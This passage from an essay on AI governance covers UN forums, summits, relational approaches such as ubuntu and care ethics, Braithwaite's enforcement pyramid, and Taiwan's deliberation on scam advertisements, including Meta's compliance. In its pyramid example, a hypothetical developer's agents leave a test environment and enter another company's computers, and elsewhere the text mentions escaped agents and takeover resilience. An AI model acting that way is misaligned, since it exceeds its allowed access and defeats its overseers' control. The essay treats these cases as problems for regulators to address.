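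Attendance was broad, but participants agreed on little. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was the most promising common theme. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations beforehand, governments had ranked building countries' capacity first, whereas most other groups had put safety first.

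According to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs found growing agreement that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. This is close to the premise of polycentric governance, but it creates no commitments. The Dialogue's current mandate provides for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, as saying that agreement among its 193 members is "almost impossible".

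### Summits, standards and rival organisations

A separate series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023. At the summit in India in February 2026, 90 countries endorsed the final declaration, up from about 60 the year before, according to RSIS's *Governing AI Beyond the Hype* (2026). The declaration's commitments are voluntary, and countries sign more readily when little is required of them. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by the campaign group Global Partners Digital, complained that the summit covered almost every AI topic, in discussions too fragmented to build a coalition around any of them.

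Technical standards attract less attention but can have more effect, because governments can write them into law or contracts. Tanner and colleagues note that a European committee approved the first of its standards supporting the AI Act in the summer of 2026. California and New York have also coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, which makes reports in the two states easier to compare.

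Having many forums also allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer it wants. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will be based in Shanghai (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which focuses on supply chains for chips and AI and had 24 signatories after its June summit. The two are not entirely closed camps, since the UN Secretary-General attended the signing in Shanghai and the founding agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

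Forum shopping can also stall a proposal. Global Partners Digital lists five forums where governments might agree on "red lines" for AI: technical standards bodies, the OECD and its AI partnership, the G7, the UN Dialogue, and the next summit, in Switzerland. A government that dislikes red lines can argue in each forum that the issue belongs in another.

### When many centres help and when they don't

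Turbov's *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) makes the best case for this patchwork. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies were converging on similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection. He argues that rules need only be functionally equivalent, achieving the same result by different means. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials with final authority, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them. If politics blocks work in one forum, it can continue in others.

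This flexibility is valuable, but similar priorities do not guarantee similar protection. Someone refused a loan in one country may learn that an AI system made the decision but have no way to challenge it. In another country, an official may be able to reverse the decision, but only if the applicant finds out there is something to contest. Many of the intentions that organisations set out in documents also have no means of enforcement.

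Whether many centres are an advantage depends on the task. Suppose ten organisations independently examine a model, and each has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Now suppose ten developers have the same dangerous capability, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its weights private. The chance that all of them do so is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

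Governance by many centres therefore works well for finding problems and trying out remedies, because only one centre has to succeed. It works badly for holding something back, since that fails if any one centre fails. The advantage in finding problems shrinks if the organisations all use the same tests, because they will tend to miss the same things. Common rules for frontier developers would make holding back more likely to succeed, which is why some people want an international agreement to halt development, despite the obstacles.

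The forums also lack the enforcement powers that made the Montreal Protocol effective. None of them can inspect a data centre or restrict trade with a country that refuses to take part. National governments could apply some of that pressure, for example by buying AI only from developers that report incidents in an agreed format. The UN's AI panel also reports to a Dialogue that has no limits in place, unlike the ozone treaty's scientists, who reported to governments that had already agreed how to tighten the treaty's limits.

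## Relational approaches to governing AI

The villagers whom Ostrom studied kept to their grazing rules partly because they had to go on living together. Relational governance tries to use the same pressure on AI by regulating the continuing relationships of obligation and participation among developers, users and affected communities. Some authors count AI systems as parties too. An official enforcing a relational rule would look at what a developer owes the people its system affects, whether they can object, and what follows if the developer ignores them, whereas an official enforcing a chip control counts chips.

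### Ubuntu and Indigenous thought

Ubuntu is a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, often summed up as the idea that a person is a person through other people. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), an announcement of Sabelo Mhlambi's paper of the same title, describes the harms of automated decision-making as essentially violations of this relational idea of a person. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi wants this idea to replace the belief that rationality is what makes someone a person.

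Relational approaches change what counts as harm. A lender's model might predict defaults accurately and still cut a whole district off from credit, hurting shops and families that never applied for a loan. A regulator who checks only whether the model treated each applicant correctly would miss this harm.

Privacy law usually lets each person decide whether to consent to sharing their data, but a genetic test also reveals something about the customer's brothers and sisters. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes how ubuntu and other relational frameworks therefore challenge the idea that individuals can fully exercise data rights alone.

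The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, came out of two workshops in Hawaii. Under its guidelines, developers should design for a particular place and community, treat AI systems as part of a web of mutual obligations, and respect Indigenous communities' control over their own data. Some contributors extend those obligations to the machines themselves and to the materials they are made from. The contributors do not claim to speak for all Indigenous peoples.

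Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put community authority over data into practice. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days. The broadcaster used the recordings to build speech recognition software, and it licenses its data only for uses that benefit Māori. But in 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the web that included more than a thousand hours of Māori. A community that restricts access to its own archive can't easily stop a company from finding recordings of the same language elsewhere.

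Tech Policy Press's *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* adds that many existing governance models assume strong regulators, mature infrastructure and a domestic AI industry, which many African countries lack. These gaps are a good reason not to copy European or American law wholesale, but they also mean that the communities with the best claim to reciprocity are often least able to enforce it.

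### Care ethics and civic participation

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have tried to turn relational ideas into procedures. They build on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who describes care as a process in which someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, does the work competently, and finds out from the recipient whether it helped. *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025) introduced a framework of six principles. The practical measures in the table come from the Civic AI project's list of answers to critics.

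| Principle | An example of what it would require |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Asking large numbers of affected people what they need |
| Responsibility | A contract with the community, with money set aside to compensate for failures |
| Competence | Trial runs, and automatic reversal if the system breaches its limits |
| Responsiveness | Tests that affected communities write themselves |
| Solidarity | The right to move one's data and contacts to another service |
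| Symbiosis | Local systems with a limited purpose, which people can retire |

A city buying an AI system to translate for hospital patients could sign a contract that requires the supplier to deposit money before the system goes into use and lets patients' groups write tests in their own languages. If the system failed a test, it would pause automatically, and the supplier could not argue about whether the failure was serious enough to justify the pause.

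Tang and Green call a local system of this kind a "kami", after the spirits that watch over particular places in Shinto. It should have no ambition beyond its task and should treat its own shutdown as a success. That is an attractive design goal, but reliably giving a very capable system this disposition is an unsolved technical problem.

Tang (2025) objects in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* that a few researchers and executives now decide what "aligned" means for billions of users. She prefers something like Community Notes on the social network X, which displays a volunteer's correction only if people with differing views rate it helpful. This approach works for questions of value, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, but it cannot establish whether a model can help make a virus. Civic AI accepts that factual questions belong to scientists, courts and other institutions that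 are open to correction.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* calls existing control methods "indispensable", particularly for technical safeguards, and does not present its framework as a substitute for technical control.

### Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid

Regulatory theory deals more directly with companies that won't cooperate. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that officials should normally begin with dialogue and become more severe only if it fails. They picture the options as a pyramid, with dialogue at the wide base because most cases should end there.

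Here is how the pyramid might apply to a developer whose agents have left a test environment and entered another company's computers:

1. Persuasion. Officials meet the developer's engineers, work out what went wrong and agree on a date for better isolation.
2. Warning letter. The date passes without the repair. The regulator sets a final deadline in writing and names the penalty.
3. Civil penalty. The developer misses that deadline too, and the regulator fines it.
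4. Criminal penalty. Investigators find that managers falsified the test records, and prosecutors charge them.
5. Suspension. The developer still runs unsafe tests, so the regulator halts all work on agents of that capability until outside inspectors approve the new set-up.
6. Revocation. The developer evades the suspension and permanently loses its licence to train or run such models.

If the developer starts to cooperate, officials move back down to a milder level. Each level suits a different kind of company. Persuasion is enough for one that wants to comply, penalties work on one that weighs costs against benefits, and suspension or revocation is for one that responds to neither. Officials can't know in advance which kind they are dealing with, but they learn from how the company reacts.

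Starting gently saves money and encourages companies to talk openly about their mistakes. Some evidence for this approach comes from Australian nursing homes, where Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found that compliance later improved most when inspectors had clearly disapproved of failings but treated managers with respect. It did worse when inspectors humiliated managers or let failings pass.

The lower levels of enforcement depend on the upper ones, because a company has much less reason to take a polite request seriously if refusing has no consequences. The European Commission can already use most of the levels, but California and New York cannot go beyond fines.

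A regulator also needs enough time to escalate from persuasion to penalties. If the first breach could kill thousands of people, it makes no sense to wait for it and then start with a conversation. Ayres and Braithwaite treat starting with persuasion as a presumption that officials can set aside, so a regulator could demand an immediate halt to the most dangerous tests.

### Taiwan's 2024 deliberation

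Advocates of relational governance often cite Taiwan's response to fraudulent advertising. Scammers used AI to make advertisements in which famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, appeared to offer investment advice. Fraud losses roughly doubled between 2019 and 2023, to NT$8.9 billion, according to police figures in the Taipei Times (2024). Police had ordered platforms to remove more than 100,000 investment fraud advertisements, but a legislator complained that the same ones kept reappearing.

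The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, commissioned a deliberative poll, a method in which a random sample of people answer a survey, discuss the subject with one another and with experts, and answer the survey again. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that the organisers texted 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, and that 447 people met online on 23 March 2024 in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people who worked in digital industries.

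Participants watched two short videos and then met in groups for two discussion sessions on a platform built at Stanford University. Software moderated the groups, and each group chose two questions to put to a panel of experts. In total, 436 people stayed to the end and completed both surveys.

Besides fraudulent advertising, they considered whether large platforms should regulate themselves more strictly or face more government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to detect deception, help users and raise standards.

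Accounts of what they decided differ. Tang's website lists three proposals: platforms should label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, platforms should be liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and the government should slow down services that refuse to comply. In a keynote, Tang (2026) said that 85% endorsed the main package and the rest could live with it. Liu also reports about 85% support, but for stronger self-regulation by large platforms, a much milder demand than liability. Support for platforms using new technology to identify AI-generated content was 89%, only 2.6 percentage points higher than before the discussion.

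Both figures of 85% could be correct if they refer to different questions. The official summary, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, mentions neither liability nor slowing down services, but it records that participants wanted the public to help set AI rules, along with penalties and enforcement. There is therefore better evidence that they wanted firmer rules than that they chose this particular package.

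That spring, Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, lists three requests: label AI-generated content, suspend accounts that persistently post deceptive material, and attach signatures or watermarks that show where an image came from. The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Tang told them she was not speaking as a regulator, but added that an upcoming anti-fraud law would include some of the measures.

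Taiwan's cabinet approved a draft of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in May 2024, and the Act took effect on 31 July. It requires large platforms to verify advertisers' identities, publish transparency reports and remove fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of an official notice, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Foreign platforms must also appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and can face penalties if they don't, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

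The law had other causes besides the deliberation. Legislators had already ordered platforms in 2023 to verify anyone advertising financial products, and rising fraud put pressure on legislators to go further. Still, public support may have made the law easier to pass. *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, by the Taiwanese research group IORG, notes that two broader proposals to regulate digital services, in 2018 and 2022, never reached deliberation in the legislature.

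### What happened to the advertisements

The ministry says stricter regulation reduced investment scam advertisements by 96% and those impersonating other people by 94%. These figures appear in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents. In Meta's tests, verification had a much smaller immediate effect, a drop of up to 29% in Taiwan and Singapore.

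Meta's estimate comes from a test of verification alone, while the ministry's figures reflect everything Taiwan did over about a year, including an AI system that scans advertisements on Meta's platform and a website where citizens report them. In the keynote, Tang credits the fall to giving people a voice rather than to a smarter filter, but the ministry's list of measures suggests that better detection also helped.

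Tang has also written that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025, which is an exaggeration. That summer, Taipei's city government reported that Meta was missing the 24-hour deadline. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still asking platforms to improve their detection and keep banned advertisers from returning. Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024.

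Meta's path to compliance closely follows Braithwaite's pyramid. Taiwanese regulators first privately asked the company to verify financial advertisers and respond to reports within a day. Meta asked for more time, and the regulators agreed. When it still hadn't satisfied them, they required it to verify every advertiser and warned of a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement.

Meta's staff estimated that about $342 million of its yearly advertising business in Taiwan broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. About 1,900 fines would cancel out that sum. The staff concluded that disobeying would cost more than leaving the market, and Meta hurried to meet the deadline. Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations. Citizens may have helped make the rules legitimate, but the threat at the top of the enforcement pyramid changed Meta's calculation.

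### Unwilling and distant companies

Dialogue alone achieved much less elsewhere. Meta's documents describe a "reactive only" policy, under which the company accepts universal advertiser verification only where the law requires it. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, which would be nearly $8 billion a year at the 2024 level.

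In Japan, Meta staff identified the search terms people used to look for scams in the company's public ad library. They then repeatedly searched for those terms and deleted what they found, so that the results looked cleaner to regulators. Meta says this was a genuine way of removing scams. In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators draft a voluntary charter that, according to one of the company's lobbyists, contained no new commitments.

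These episodes show that a company can use the cooperative stage of responsive regulation to delay, shape the rules and influence what officials see. Short deadlines and independent measurements would make this harder. A rule that automatically moves a case up the pyramid when a deadline passes would also help, since officials who have built a good relationship with a company may be reluctant to end it.

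Civic AI accepts that monopolies can't be relied on to behave better voluntarily, so it proposes changing companies' incentives through public purchasing, publicly funded alternatives, and laws that let users leave a service without losing their contacts. These measures can influence foreign companies that want customers in the country, but they can't influence companies that do no business there or scammers who place fraudulent advertisements.

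Success in one country can also harm people in others. When Meta blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to users elsewhere. Meta's staff recognised that this moved both the revenue and the harm. Civic AI says Japan is now hurrying to pass a similar law, so the displacement may eventually lead other countries to act. Until they do, some of the harm falls on their residents, who had no say in Taiwan's law.

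### Scale and representation

A deliberation doesn't need more participants just because a country is larger. If the 436 people had been a purely random sample, the margin of error on a result of 85% would be:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 436) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

That is practically the same for Taiwan's 23 million people as for India's 1.4 billion. But the formula assumes that those who took part resemble those who didn't. Fewer than one in a hundred of the phone numbers contacted produced a valid response, and people who answer a government text message and give up an afternoon are probably more interested in politics than average. Organisers can balance the sample by age, region and education, but not easily by trust in government.

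Civic AI responds to the objection that deliberation is too slow by proposing that citizens would set lasting limits. Operators could then act quickly within them, without a new assembly for every model update. This works if the limits concern principles, such as who is liable for fraud, but less well if they depend on technical facts that change every few months.

Representation is even harder for approaches that rely on existing communities. Elders, religious leaders or tribal councils may speak for a community in ways that some members reject, and appeals to harmony can pressure those members to stay silent. Civic AI proposes protecting basic rights first and letting people leave, but leaving is harder when people depend on a service, such as the only hospital in town, than when they are unhappy with a social network.

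Participation can also increase trust before it gives people any power. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people AI may affect, but also states that it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which public plans and inventories win trust before anyone can use them to challenge a decision. They suggest asking where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the mistake. Unless a relational scheme specifies both, affected people depend on the developer's goodwill.

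### Catastrophic misuse

Relational and containment-minded authors disagree partly about which harms matter most. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls for strict global control to prevent extinction, with one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants marginalised communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. A community assembly is well suited to deciding whether a welfare office should use an algorithm, but it can do little to stop someone secretly making a pathogen, because that person has no continuing relationship that anyone could use to restrain them.

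Civic AI's support for open-weight models makes this problem worse. Tang acknowledges that open models can make misuse easier and proposes citizen-led checks, but those checks would apply only to a community's own system.

Much like Kapoor and Narayanan, Civic AI argues that a world of many small, local systems would be harder to take over than one with a single point of failure. It doesn't claim to cover weapons or to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence from the inside. It also offers no way to stop a developer from building a dangerous system, and many small systems might not be much of an obstacle to a far more capable one.

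Defenders of relational governance can reply that containment depends on relationships too. Chip controls need cooperative allies, and nuclear inspections need access that a state can withdraw, as Iran did. A regulator that has strong legal powers but is not trusted may hear about an escaped agent only after it has done damage.

Regulators would still need coercion, but this reply affects how they should use it. A developer that expects an immediate fine has a reason to hide a near miss. NASA has run a reporting programme to address this problem in American aviation since 1976. Regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI regulator could offer developers the same terms for failures in testing, and keep its most severe penalties for those that conceal them.
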